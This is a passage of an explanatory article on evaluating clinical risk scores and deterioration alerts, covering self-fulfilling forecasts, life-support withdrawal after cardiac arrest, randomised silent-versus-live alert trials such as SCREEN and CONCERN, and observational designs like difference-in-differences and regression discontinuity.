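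A weaker result holds however many features the model has and whichever patients staff treated before deployment. Calibrated forecasts add up, on average, to the number of outcomes. If a model is calibrated before and after deployment and the mix of patients and readings is the same, the forecasts have the same total both times, so the number of outcomes cannot have changed. If a ward score has kept its calibration since launch, an evaluator should therefore doubt that its alerts have reduced deterioration, unless the mix of patients or readings has also changed.

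Forecasts that are calibrated only after deployment can still change outcomes. A ward could refit its score to give flagged patients a 20% risk, and the new forecasts would be calibrated while the alerts went on preventing 20 deteriorations. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that stay calibrated while people act on them, even if people's reactions change abruptly.

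Well-calibrated forecasts can still be far from the outcome every day. In the threshold example from the first section, a published forecast below 30 leads to 40 cases and one of 30 or more leads to 10. A forecaster could publish 29 on two days out of three, chosen at random, and 30 on the others. Cases would average 30 a day and forecasts just over 29, so an evaluator who grouped similar forecasts together would find them well calibrated, even though every day had either 40 cases or 10. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

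Calibration before deployment also doesn't show whether to treat. In the second section's example, staff treated half of 100 similar patients, and 30% deteriorated because the risk was 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If the treatment were harmful, with a risk of 10% without it and 50% with it, 30% would also have deteriorated. A 30% forecast would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, but staff should treat everyone in the first case and no one in the second. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, prove a version of this for continuous doses and outcomes.

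Nyberg and colleagues also simulate a perfectly rational doctor who learns from a model's forecasts. Suppose a model gives a cancer patient two months to live. If the patients in the training records had minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend the patient's life, but if they had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care is probably kinder. In the simulation, one wrong belief about how those earlier patients were treated can lead the doctor to worse decisions with the model than without it. In the paper's worked example, telling the doctor the average past dose corrects the mistake, which is a good reason for developers to publish it.

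### Outside the simple setting

Few hospitals treated everyone or no one before they bought a model, and once they didn't, the table of rises and falls stops working. Suppose staff used to treat half of 100 high-risk patients and half of 100 low-risk patients, chosen at random, and 45 and 25 of them deteriorated. With the model, staff treat all the high-risk patients and none of the others. Two hospitals could then see quite different results:

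| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients: risk untreated, treated | 60%, 30% | 50%, 40% |
| Low-risk patients: risk untreated, treated | 30%, 20% | 40%, 10% |
| Deteriorations before the model (of 200) | 70 | 70 |
| Deteriorations with the model (of 200) | 60 | 80 |
| AUC before, after | 0.61, 0.50 | 0.61, 0.50 |

Hospitals A and B have the same records before deployment and the same fall in AUC afterwards, but the model prevents 10 deteriorations in hospital A and causes 10 in hospital B.

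The size of a fall in AUC also does not show how much the alerts help. If the extra nurses from the first section halve deterioration among both flagged and unflagged patients, the alerts prevent 25 cases, but the AUC falls only from 0.87 to 0.86. It fell much further when the alerts prevented 20 cases, all among flagged patients.

The proofs also assume that staff follow the threshold strictly, which installing a model doesn't guarantee. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) adds that a stored prediction doesn't show whether the clinician saw it. An unchanged AUC after deployment may mean only that clinicians didn't look at the predictions.

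Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They offer their table as a way to work out afterwards whether a model that skipped proper testing did harm, and do not recommend it for assessing new models. Their conclusion that a model with a steady AUC can still be unsafe is much better supported than the table, because one counterexample is enough to prove it. Allowing more features and messier policies adds more ways for this to happen.

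Inferring benefit from accuracy requires extra assumptions. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a randomised trial of one model to calculate upper and lower bounds on how patients would fare with a newer model not tested in a trial. It explicitly assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, and that the prediction does not affect whether it turns out to be correct.

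These assumptions are plausible for software that reads chest X-rays, because its report doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. Forecasts of deterioration break the second assumption whenever staff prevent the deterioration. The radiotherapy model breaks the first, because its accurate forecasts caused patients with fast-growing tumours to lose an effective treatment.

### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

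Doctors have long faced the self-fulfilling version of this problem, usually without software. Many people remain in a coma after being resuscitated from a cardiac arrest. Doctors use brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity and bedside examinations to forecast whether they will recover. If the outlook is poor, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes one such patient, a 62-year-old called Hans. It accepts that withdrawing life support can be highly reasonable, but notes that nobody can learn from the mistake if the forecast was wrong.

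Suppose 100 patients are forecast not to wake, but 10 of them would if life support continued. If doctors withdraw it from all 100, none wakes, and the forecast appears correct for every patient, although it would have been wrong for 10. As in the radiotherapy case, everyone starts on the treatment and the patients with poor prospects lose it.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often such forecasts might be wrong. They studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one US centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and survived to leave hospital, and 340 left hospital still unresponsive or were declared brain-dead. The other 1,431 died in ways that left their prospects uncertain. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ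 failure or another arrest, and the researchers counted them in this group because earlier decisions might have limited their treatment.

Groups of three or four specialists, from a panel of 38, reviewed each uncertain case. Each specialist separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge if life support had continued:

| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it this high | All experts thought it this high |
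|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 cases (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

The 64% figure, which the paper puts first, counts every case in which at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. The median estimate was below 1%, so most of these forecasts were probably right. But every expert put the chance below 1% in only 518 cases (36%), so some of the other forecasts could easily have been wrong.

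Elmer and colleagues had no outcomes to check these opinions against. The experts knew that the patients had died, and had learned to judge such cases in hospitals where withdrawing life support hides mistaken predictions. As a partial test, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes. The experts' median estimate was that these patients were more likely than not to wake, and the most pessimistic was a 25–50% chance. The experts could therefore recognise patients who did well, but this doesn't show how well they judged the doubtful cases.

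Without such a judgment, evaluators can learn very little from the records. If they count every uncertain death as a possible recovery, the share of patients with good outcomes could be anywhere from 26% to 86%.

Timing is a further concern. When staff withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook, they did so within 76 hours of the arrest in half of cases. A quarter of the patients who woke did so after 91 hours. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* covers 1,829 patients from a large trial of temperature control. Staff withdrew life support from just over a third of patients, both among those who had the trial's formal assessment of their outlook and among those who didn't. The median time to withdrawal was 141 hours with the assessment and 53 hours without it, although neurological reasons for withdrawal were less common in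 the group without it.

Some evidence suggests, however, that the danger of self-fulfilling forecasts lies mainly in early withdrawals of life support and unclear cases, rather than in forecasts that follow strict criteria. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* comes from a hospital that combines several tests and usually waits at least seven days. Staff continued life support for some patients despite poor findings, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study of the European guideline's method, which made no false forecasts of a poor outcome when any two kinds of test agreed. At the paper's own hospital, though, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis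 was indeterminate.

### A forecast that retraining makes worse

A human forecaster may have doubts, but Balcarcel and colleagues describe how software could build the same mistake into a rule for intensive care. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to decide who may have ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose forecast survival is below 10%. Based on records for 2015–20, the model forecasts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore refuses them ECMO from 2020 to 2025, and more of them die. When the developers retrain the model on those years, its forecast drops to 0%. If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the records won't show it, because none of these patients get the treatment.

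A threshold on survival is the wrong rule here even if the 9% is accurate, because it doesn't account for how much ECMO would improve a patient's chances. Balcarcel and colleagues contrast transplant patients, whom ECMO might save despite their high risk, with people in end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, for whom ECMO may be futile. They rank models that leave out treatment as the least desirable option for guiding such decisions.

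The usual checks would not expose the problem. Without ECMO, the patients with the worst forecasts do even worse, so the AUC tends to rise. After retraining, the model is also perfectly calibrated for these patients, because it forecasts that none will survive and none does. The records could show that the forecast was wrong only if the hospital gave ECMO to some patients below the threshold.

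## Randomised trials of alerts

A hospital can find out what would have happened without its alerts by withholding some of them from staff at random. The software still scores every patient and stores every alert. Patients whose alerts are withheld form the *silent arm* of the trial. Unlike a silent run before launch, the trial also has a *live arm*, made up of patients whose alerts reach staff.

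### Two answers from one trial

A randomised trial of alerts can measure both a score's positive predictive value under usual care and the effect of staff responding to its alerts. Suppose the strong score from the first section flags 100 patients, and the software shows staff the alerts for 50 of them, chosen at random. In the silent arm, where staff don't see the alerts, 20 of the 50 patients deteriorate, compared with 10 of the 50 in the live arm. The silent patients were selected at random and got usual care, so the positive predictive value under usual care is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The risk in the live arm is 20%, so the response halved the risk.

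The software gave every flagged patient a one-half chance of a silent alert, so each silent patient counts twice, which gives 40 deteriorations per 100 flagged patients. This is inverse probability weighting, but it doesn't require a model of the staff's choices. Another 10 of the 900 unflagged patients deteriorated, so sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%. The trial also provides ρ, the risk ratio that Schuler and colleagues had to assume. Here it is 10/20, or 0.5, so showing every alert would prevent (1 − 0.5) × 40 = 20 deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

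| | Deteriorate in silent arm (of 50) | Deteriorate in live arm (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong score, response halves the risk | 20 | 10 |
| Strong score, useless response | 20 | 20 |
| Weak score, response halves the risk | 10 | 5 |
| Weak score, useless response | 10 | 10 |

A hospital that shows every alert has only the data in the right-hand column, where the first and last rows are identical, so it cannot tell those two cases apart. A trial would lose its advantage over such a hospital if it pooled the two arms to report accuracy. In the first row, pooling would give 30 deteriorations among 100 flagged patients, but 30% is not the positive predictive value in either arm.

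With 50 patients per arm, both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 26% to 54% for the positive predictive value and from 2 to 38 percentage points for the reduction in risk from the response.

### Alert, patient, ward or period

The software could randomise each alert separately. This gives the most cases for a given number of patients and suits questions about the next hour, such as whether a nurse reaches the bedside sooner. It works badly for outcomes over a day or a hospital stay. In *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients Hospitalized*, Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013) counted an average of 1.8 alerts per flagged patient. If the software hides a patient's noon alert, it may therefore still show staff one at four o'clock. Outcomes in the silent arm then reflect the risk without the noon alert, not the risk without any alerts.

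Randomising each patient once, at the first alert, avoids this if the software keeps the same assignment for the rest of the stay. The two arms then start out alike, so the evaluator can compare flagged patients directly, which greatly reduces the number of patients needed. The planning figures for SCREEN, a Saudi trial of sepsis alerts, illustrate the reduction. In *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021) expected 18.3% of ward patients to trigger an alert and 8.16% of those to die in hospital. They assumed that patients with sepsis would account for 90% of deaths among flagged patients, and that alerts would halve these deaths. Mortality across all patients would then fall only from 3.13% to 2.46%. Ignoring similarities between patients on the same ward, a trial would need about 19,000 admissions to detect that fall,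 but only about 7,500 if it compared just the flagged patients, who would number about 1,400.

The objection to randomising patients is that the same staff look after both arms. Nurses who get alerts for some patients learn which signs trigger them and may start looking for those signs in everyone. Suppose this prevents 5 of the 20 deteriorations that would have occurred in the silent arm. With only 15 left, the positive predictive value appears to be 30% instead of 40%, and the response appears to cut the risk by a third instead of a half. But staff who rely on alerts may also assume that a patient without one is fine, or a response team busy with live alerts may reach the silent patients late. Either would make outcomes in the silent arm worse than under usual care and make the alerts look more effective than they are.

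Randomising whole wards keeps most habits on their own side of the trial, and it is the natural choice when the alerts come with training or new working routines. The price is precision. Patients on one ward share nurses, doctors and often illnesses, so their outcomes resemble each other. Statisticians express this as an intra-cluster correlation, ICC, and divide the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

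where m is the number of patients per ward. Bailey's trial had 2,353 flagged patients on eight wards, or about 294 per ward. With an ICC of only 0.01, they carry as much information as roughly 600 independent patients. Adding wards helps much more than adding months.

A third design switches a ward's alerts on and off, so that each ward serves as its own comparison. Leisman, Deng and colleagues tested automated sepsis alerts this way at one hospital, alternating the allocation every seven days for a year. The patients are probably similar from week to week, but the staff are the same people, and they carry what they learned in a live week into the next silent one. Alternation is also predictable, so people could time admissions or other changes around it. A random order of weeks would prevent this.

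In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every ward starts with its alerts silent, and wards go live in a random order until all of them have the alerts. No ward goes back to silent alerts, so staff don't have to unlearn habits they formed while the alerts were live. But patients with live alerts come mostly from the later months, so anything else that changes during the trial can look like an effect of the alerts.

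### Fairness to the silent arm

In the silent arm of a trial, the software identifies patients in danger but doesn't alert staff. This can be fair if nobody knows whether the alerts help, because these patients get the same care they would have had without the software and avoid any harm from needless treatment. The argument is weaker once staff depend on the alerts, which is why the hospitals studied by Wong and colleagues refused to silence their sepsis model.

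Some safeguards interfere little with a trial. In *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) let ward nurses call the hospital's rapid response team for any patient in either arm. An independent board planned to review safety at the halfway point. The ethics committee waived individual consent, which is common when a trial changes only which routine messages staff receive.

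A hospital might also decide to show every alert above some very high score. This protects the patients who look sickest, but the trial then has no silent patients in that range from which to estimate usual-care risk. It may be better to agree the exception in advance and report results only for scores below the threshold. A stepped wedge makes a silent arm easier for managers to accept because every ward eventually gets the alerts, but patients admitted during the silent months are still treated without them.

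### Why two early trials found no benefit

Bailey and colleagues randomised eight medical wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis in 2011. They ranked the wards by past alert rates, paired wards with adjacent ranks and randomly chose one ward from each pair to receive alerts. The software scored patients on all eight wards, but only on the chosen wards did it page the charge nurse, who was supposed to assess the patient and call the doctor, or the rapid response team if the patient already looked very ill.

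| | Silent wards | Live wards |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,120 | 9,911 |
| Flagged patients | 1,159 | 1,194 |
| Flagged patients moved to intensive care | 166 (14.3%) | 192 (16.1%) |
| Flagged patients who died | 117 (10.1%) | 127 (10.6%) |
| Unflagged patients moved to intensive care | 260 (2.9%) | 252 (2.9%) |

Flagged patients did no better on the wards with live alerts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in transfers to intensive care runs from about 1 percentage point lower to 5 points higher with alerts. That interval is too narrow because, like the trial's own tests, it treats patients on the same ward as independent.

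Bailey and colleagues reported accuracy for both arms together, with a sensitivity of 41% and a positive predictive value of 15% for transfers. The figures for usual care can be calculated from their counts by arm. On the silent wards, sensitivity was 39% (166 of 426) and positive predictive value was 14%. Pooling made little difference here because the alerts changed so little. If the alerts had worked, the pooled figures would have been wrong for usual care by an amount that depended on how well they worked.

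The forecast was therefore informative, though far from complete. In the silent group, patients it flagged were five times as likely as the others to go to intensive care and more than eight times as likely to die. The pager message may have failed for other reasons. Nobody recorded whether the nurses called the doctors, or whether any call changed a patient's treatment. Bailey and colleagues also suggest that the alerts may have given the nurses no new information.

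A null result can come from a poor forecast, from alerts that staff ignore or already know about, or from a response that doesn't work. An evaluator can tell these apart by comparing how often flagged patients had the outcome in the silent arm and how often staff responded in each arm:

| Cause of the null result | Outcomes among silent flagged patients | Responses to flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
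| Poor forecast | Little more common than among unflagged patients | More common in the live arm |
| Staff ignore the alerts | Much more common | Equally rare in both arms |
| Staff already know | Much more common | Equally common in both arms |
| Ineffective response | Much more common | Clearly more common in the live arm |

Trials must define "response" the same way in both arms. Bedside reviews, doctors' visits and first doses of antibiotics can be counted in both, but acknowledgements of the alert cannot, because staff never see the silent alerts. Even a treatment that works well when given early may look useless if the alerts come only minutes before the outcome.

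Kollef and colleagues tried a stronger response to alerts at the same hospital. Between January and May 2013, 571 of 4,731 patients on eight medical wards triggered an alert, and the software randomised each at that moment. It sent the alerts for 286 patients to a nurse on the rapid response team, with instructions to respond within 20 minutes, and hid the alerts for the other 285 from all staff.

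Transfers to intensive care were 17.8% in the live arm and 18.2% in the silent arm, and deaths were 7.3% and 7.7%. The silent arm again gives a positive predictive value, 18%, but calculating sensitivity would require the outcomes of the 4,160 patients who triggered no alert. The forecast did much worse than its developers had expected. They thought 75 of every 1,000 patients would trigger an alert and 30 of those would need intensive care, a positive predictive value of 40%. In the trial, 121 per 1,000 triggered one and about 22 of those needed intensive care. A likely reason is that the developers had tested a single 24-hour window for each patient, while the live software recalculated the score whenever new data arrived and sent an alert if any score crossed the threshold.

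The alerts also changed care less than the protocol suggests. A response-team nurse called the patient's own doctor for 29% of live patients and 20% of silent ones. Even if such a call halved a patient's risk of transfer, extra calls for 9% of patients would lower the transfer rate by less than one percentage point, which no trial of this size could detect. The nurse's visit may have helped without a call, but Kollef and colleagues don't report how often the nurse arrived within the 20 minutes. Live patients were more likely to have their oxygen levels monitored (7% against 2%) and less likely to start new antibiotics (32% against 42%), a difference the researchers couldn't explain. Live patients' average stay was a day shorter.

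Calls to the response team from these wards rose from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012, the year before the trial. Kollef and colleagues think staff had learned habits that made it harder to find a difference between the arms. The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit. They point out that an early transfer to intensive care can be a "soft landing" for a patient in trouble, and suggest measuring 30-day mortality instead.

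The trial was too small to show whether the alerts reduced transfers. The researchers planned for a fall in transfers from 20% to 12%, which is a large effect for a phone message. Detecting even that fall takes about 330 patients per arm by a standard two-sided calculation, and they planned for 257. The result is compatible with alerts that cut the transfer rate to 12% or raised it to 25%. To detect a fall of one fifth, from 18% to about 14%, they would have needed about 3,300 flagged patients, or nearly two years of recruiting on the same wards.

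### Two large trials that reported fewer deaths

SCREEN was much larger, a stepped-wedge trial of 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals that ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Until a ward went live, the software generated the same alerts but masked them. All wards were silent for the first two months, and then five went live at each step. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three danger signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. Live wards also got training, and a dashboard showed managers how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, with targets of 15 minutes for nurses and 30 for doctors.

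According to the appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, nurses acknowledged the alerts of 73% of flagged patients on live wards and 12% on silent wards. The silent-ward figure should have been zero, but some patients counted as silent evidently came into contact with live alerts, probably by moving to a live ward or by still being in hospital when their own ward went live. Treatment differed less than acknowledgement did. Within 12 hours of the alert, 14.4% of the live group and 6.8% of the silent group received intravenous fluids. The figures for lactate tests were 14.2% and 10.3%.

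Within 90 days, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) on wards with live alerts had died in hospital, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards with silent alerts. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with live alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), so the benefit appears only after adjustment. In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, Dr Cifu calls the benefit tiny and puts the unadjusted gain at one life per 1,000 patients, but the unadjusted death rate was slightly higher with live alerts.

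The results needed adjustment because most patients in the silent-alert group were admitted before the pandemic's later waves and most in the live-alert group during them. On admission, 11.8% of the live-alert group had Covid-19, against 5.2% of the silent-alert group. If the live-alert patients were sicker and still died no more often, the alerts may well have helped. The estimated benefit depends on how the model separates the effect of the alerts from changes over time. The usual stepped-wedge model has a separate fixed term for each period, which removes any trend that all wards share. Arabi and colleagues planned fixed terms for the hospital and for wards assigned to Covid-19, but treated periods as random effects within wards, which may remove less of a shared trend. Repeating the analysis with fixed period terms would be a useful check on the 15% estimate.

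The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the planning data, 48% of deaths were among flagged patients. If the alerts helped only those patients, a 15% fall in all deaths means they prevented nearly a third of deaths in that group. That is a lot for a change that brought fluids within 12 hours to 8 more patients in every 100 flagged. Earlier antibiotics or closer monitoring might account for some of the effect, and the training may also have improved the care of unflagged patients. The trial can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the campaign that came with them.

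Comparing only flagged patients wouldn't settle this, because the flagged patients in the two arms are not alike. On live wards 14.6% of patients triggered an alert, compared with 17.6% on silent wards. Responding to an alert can't prevent a patient's first one, so the alerts' effect on individual patients doesn't explain the gap. Either the patients differed, or staff on live wards recorded vital signs differently or gave better care from the start. The comparison would work in a trial that randomised patients at their first alert.

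Arabi and colleagues planned to analyse deaths among flagged patients in both arms, which would give the positive predictive value on silent wards. Neither appraisal includes that figure. In the planning data, from the year before the trial, the positive predictive value for death in hospital was 8%.

There were also signs of harm. Patients on live wards were more likely to need emergency resuscitation (1.0% against 0.6%) and to start kidney replacement treatment (4.5% against 3.6%), and both differences remained after adjustment. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on, were also more common. But fewer patients acquired drug-resistant bacteria and, after adjustment, fewer needed drugs to support blood pressure. Deaths after discharge were not counted, which could affect the mortality comparison if a hospital changes when it sends dying patients home.

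The CONCERN trial had a larger and simpler result. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes how CONCERN turns nurses' behaviour, such as how often and when they assess a patient, into an hourly risk score for the whole team, rather than relying mainly on vital signs. Nurses tend to check more often on patients who worry them, so the score makes doctors aware of that worry. This might explain why CONCERN succeeded where Bailey's pager message to a charge nurse failed, since nurses may already have known what the message reported.

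*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) is the protocol for a trial that randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the score and 0.95% on the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death across 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them with the system. The raw percentages imply a 42% reduction, and the difference presumably reflects adjustment. Stays were 11.2% shorter with the system.

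This is strong evidence that introducing the score, along with any accompanying changes, reduced deaths, but weaker evidence about the forecast itself. Becker's describes the control encounters as without the system, which leaves open whether the software scored those patients silently, and neither summary reports accuracy in the control units. Silent scores would have allowed a useful check. If the score helped only the patients it flagged and halved their risk of death, it must have flagged about 71% of the patients who would otherwise have died to produce a 35.6% fall overall. If silent scoring had flagged only 40% of the deaths in the control units, that would suggest that the benefit came from something other than the flags, or that the units differed to begin with.

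This score's accuracy on units where staff see it would mean little, because a nurse who sees a high score will probably check the patient more often, and more frequent checks raise the score further. Only units where nobody sees the score avoid this feedback loop.

### Newer trials and what they randomise

Few of the other trials are large enough to add much evidence on deaths. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* pooled 11 studies for mortality, only one of which was a cluster-randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised trials of sepsis alerts that mostly measured the speed of treatment. In one, in an emergency department, a warning in the patient's record together with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the other, in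 a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%.

Both trials compared only patients with sepsis, 598 in the first and 574 in the second. An alert can prompt the tests that lead to a diagnosis, so the live arm may include milder cases that would not have been diagnosed in the control arm. The review reports an AUC of 0.93 for the Thai model without separating the arms, so some of the outcomes used to calculate it may have occurred after staff acted on the alerts.

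*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested software that used a heart tracing to estimate each hospital patient's risk of death and warned the physician directly if the risk was high. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* is called a controlled trial, but it did not randomise alerts. It covers 35,627 ward admissions, of which 2,906 triggered an alert that staff were free to ignore. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients (48%) within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of this group and 2.07% of the rest. Staff decisions, not chance, determined the groups, and patients who arrested soon after an alert had little time to be reassessed first. Every alert was live, so there was no comparison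 group whose alerts were hidden from staff. The 48% is still useful as a measure of how often staff act when a response is optional.

Two trials under way or planned use designs that suit the problem better. In *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, researchers at a London hospital plan to fit 200 patients on two surgical wards with wearable monitors and randomise whether the monitors send alerts. The monitors will take the same readings from every patient, so the researchers can use the group without alerts to measure how accurate the alerts would have been. However, the same nurses will look after both groups, and 200 patients is too few to show an effect on rare outcomes such as cardiac arrest.

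The SEPTIC trials, registered in Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, randomly assign patients to one of four groups, in which the sepsis alert goes to nobody, the nurse, the prescribing clinician, or both. One trial covers emergency patients and a parallel one covers inpatients. Comparing the four groups can show whether the alert works only when it reaches the prescriber. If so, a hospital with a disappointing nurse alert would know to change the recipient before replacing the score.

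## Estimating the effect of alerts without randomisation

Most hospitals switch on alerts without running a trial. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, and only three had measured patient outcomes after the alerts went live. One of the three was the randomised Thai trial from the previous section, and the other two were observational.

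An evaluator who can't randomise needs a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. This group could be patients in hospitals that haven't started using the alerts, patients who scored just below the threshold, patients whose alerts staff answered slowly, or patients from before the launch. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have fared the same if nobody had seen an alert.

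### Hospitals that go live at different times

A health system with many hospitals can rarely launch alerts everywhere on one day, so the hospitals still waiting can serve as a comparison. Suppose that 40 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorate in both hospital A and hospital B, neither of which has live alerts. The next year A goes live, and 18 of every 100 deteriorate there. B still has no live alerts, but its rate falls to 36 of every 100 because care has improved a little everywhere. Deteriorations fell by 22 per 100 in A and by 4 per 100 in B, so the estimated effect of the alerts is the difference, 18 fewer per 100. This is called a *difference-in-differences* estimate, and it is right if A would have improved as much as B without the alerts.

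*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) evaluated Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor using a staggered rollout of this kind. After a pilot in two hospitals, another 19 went live between August 2016 and January 2019. An alert fired when a patient's risk of deterioration within 12 hours reached 8%. Ward staff did not see the score. A nurse working remotely read the patient's record and contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and called the doctor.

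To find comparable patients without alerts, the researchers recomputed the score every hour for everyone, including patients admitted in the year before the first launch. They started following each patient when the score first crossed the alert threshold. A patient in a hospital that did not yet have alerts therefore entered the study when an alert would have gone out.

| | Alerts live | No alerts yet |
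|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with a score over the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Patient died within 30 days of first crossing | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Patient went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

In the raw figures, the risk of death was 23% lower with alerts. After adjustment for the hospital, the trend over time and how ill the patients were, it was 16% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Because 8% of ward patients crossed the threshold, this amounts to about three fewer deaths per 1,000 ward patients.

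Deaths fell in all 19 hospitals, but the alerts may not explain all of the decline. The death rate among flagged patients fell by 4 to 7 percentage points in the first six hospitals to go live and by 5 to 14 in the last six. The late hospitals had only weeks or months of data with alerts to compare with three years without them, so a gradual improvement in care over those years would also produce larger falls in the late hospitals. The researchers adjusted for such a trend, and the result depends on how well they did so. Chance could also have affected the late hospitals' results, since the last six had only 71 to 385 flagged stays each after going live.

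Incomplete follow-up may have made the alerts look slightly more effective than they were. The researchers counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, and follow-up seems to have ended with the study in February 2019, when every hospital was live. About 1,000 patients a month crossed the threshold, so the final month accounts for roughly 7% of the live group. If half of that month's deaths were missing from the records, the live group's death rate would look about 3% lower than it was, a small part of the 16%.

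The order in which hospitals launched could also bias the estimate. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and transfers went first, in random order, but convenience and geography decided the order of the other 16. The analysis allows for lasting differences between hospitals, but not for hospitals that were already improving at different speeds. It also compares hospitals that launch later with those already using the alerts. If staff get better at using alerts with practice, the analysis can count some of that improvement as a general trend and subtract it, which would understate the benefit.

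It is hard to explain how the alerts saved lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences between the groups in treatments, vital-sign measurements or changes in care directives, although fewer patients in the live group died without a palliative care referral. They couldn't identify exactly what clinicians did after an alert. The records may have missed something important, such as an earlier visit to the bedside, but the researchers accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could also account for the result.

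Comparing live and silent wards over the same period avoids the problem of trends. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York, in which the software created alerts for one group but did not send them. The main worry is then that the units' patients or staff differ, and an evaluator with only four units can do little to rule this out.

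### Patients just above and just below the threshold

If alerts fire at a score of 65, a patient who scores 65.1 triggers one and a patient who scores 64.9 does not, though the two are almost equally ill. A *regression discontinuity* design uses this cut-off as a substitute for random assignment. Write S for the score, c for the threshold, and Y(1) and Y(0) for a patient's outcomes with and without an alert. If both potential outcomes change smoothly with the score near c, then

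(risk just above c) − (risk just below c) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c].

Few patients score exactly 65, so the evaluator fits a line to the outcomes on each side of that threshold and measures the gap between the lines there. Suppose the risk under usual care rises by one percentage point per point of score, from 25% at 60 to 30% at 65, and alerts lower it by 12 percentage points. Patients who score 70 then have a risk of 23%, only 2 points lower than those who score 60, because the higher-scoring patients were sicker to begin with. At 65, the lines give a risk of 30% without alerts and 18% with them, which is the full 12-point effect.

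The line fitted to scores below the threshold also estimates the risk under usual care at the threshold, without anyone switching off an alert. Ordinary records don't show this risk because staff act on the alerts (the prevention paradox), but the design recovers it only for patients whose score is at the threshold.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) applied the design at Stanford Hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. They studied the Epic Deterioration Index, which rates inpatients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted their nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist. Of 9,938 patients on four medical units, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. The main outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a rapid response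 call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

| Outcome | Change at the threshold, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation of care | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Any escalation, where scores were silent | 2.7 | −3.7 to 9.1 |

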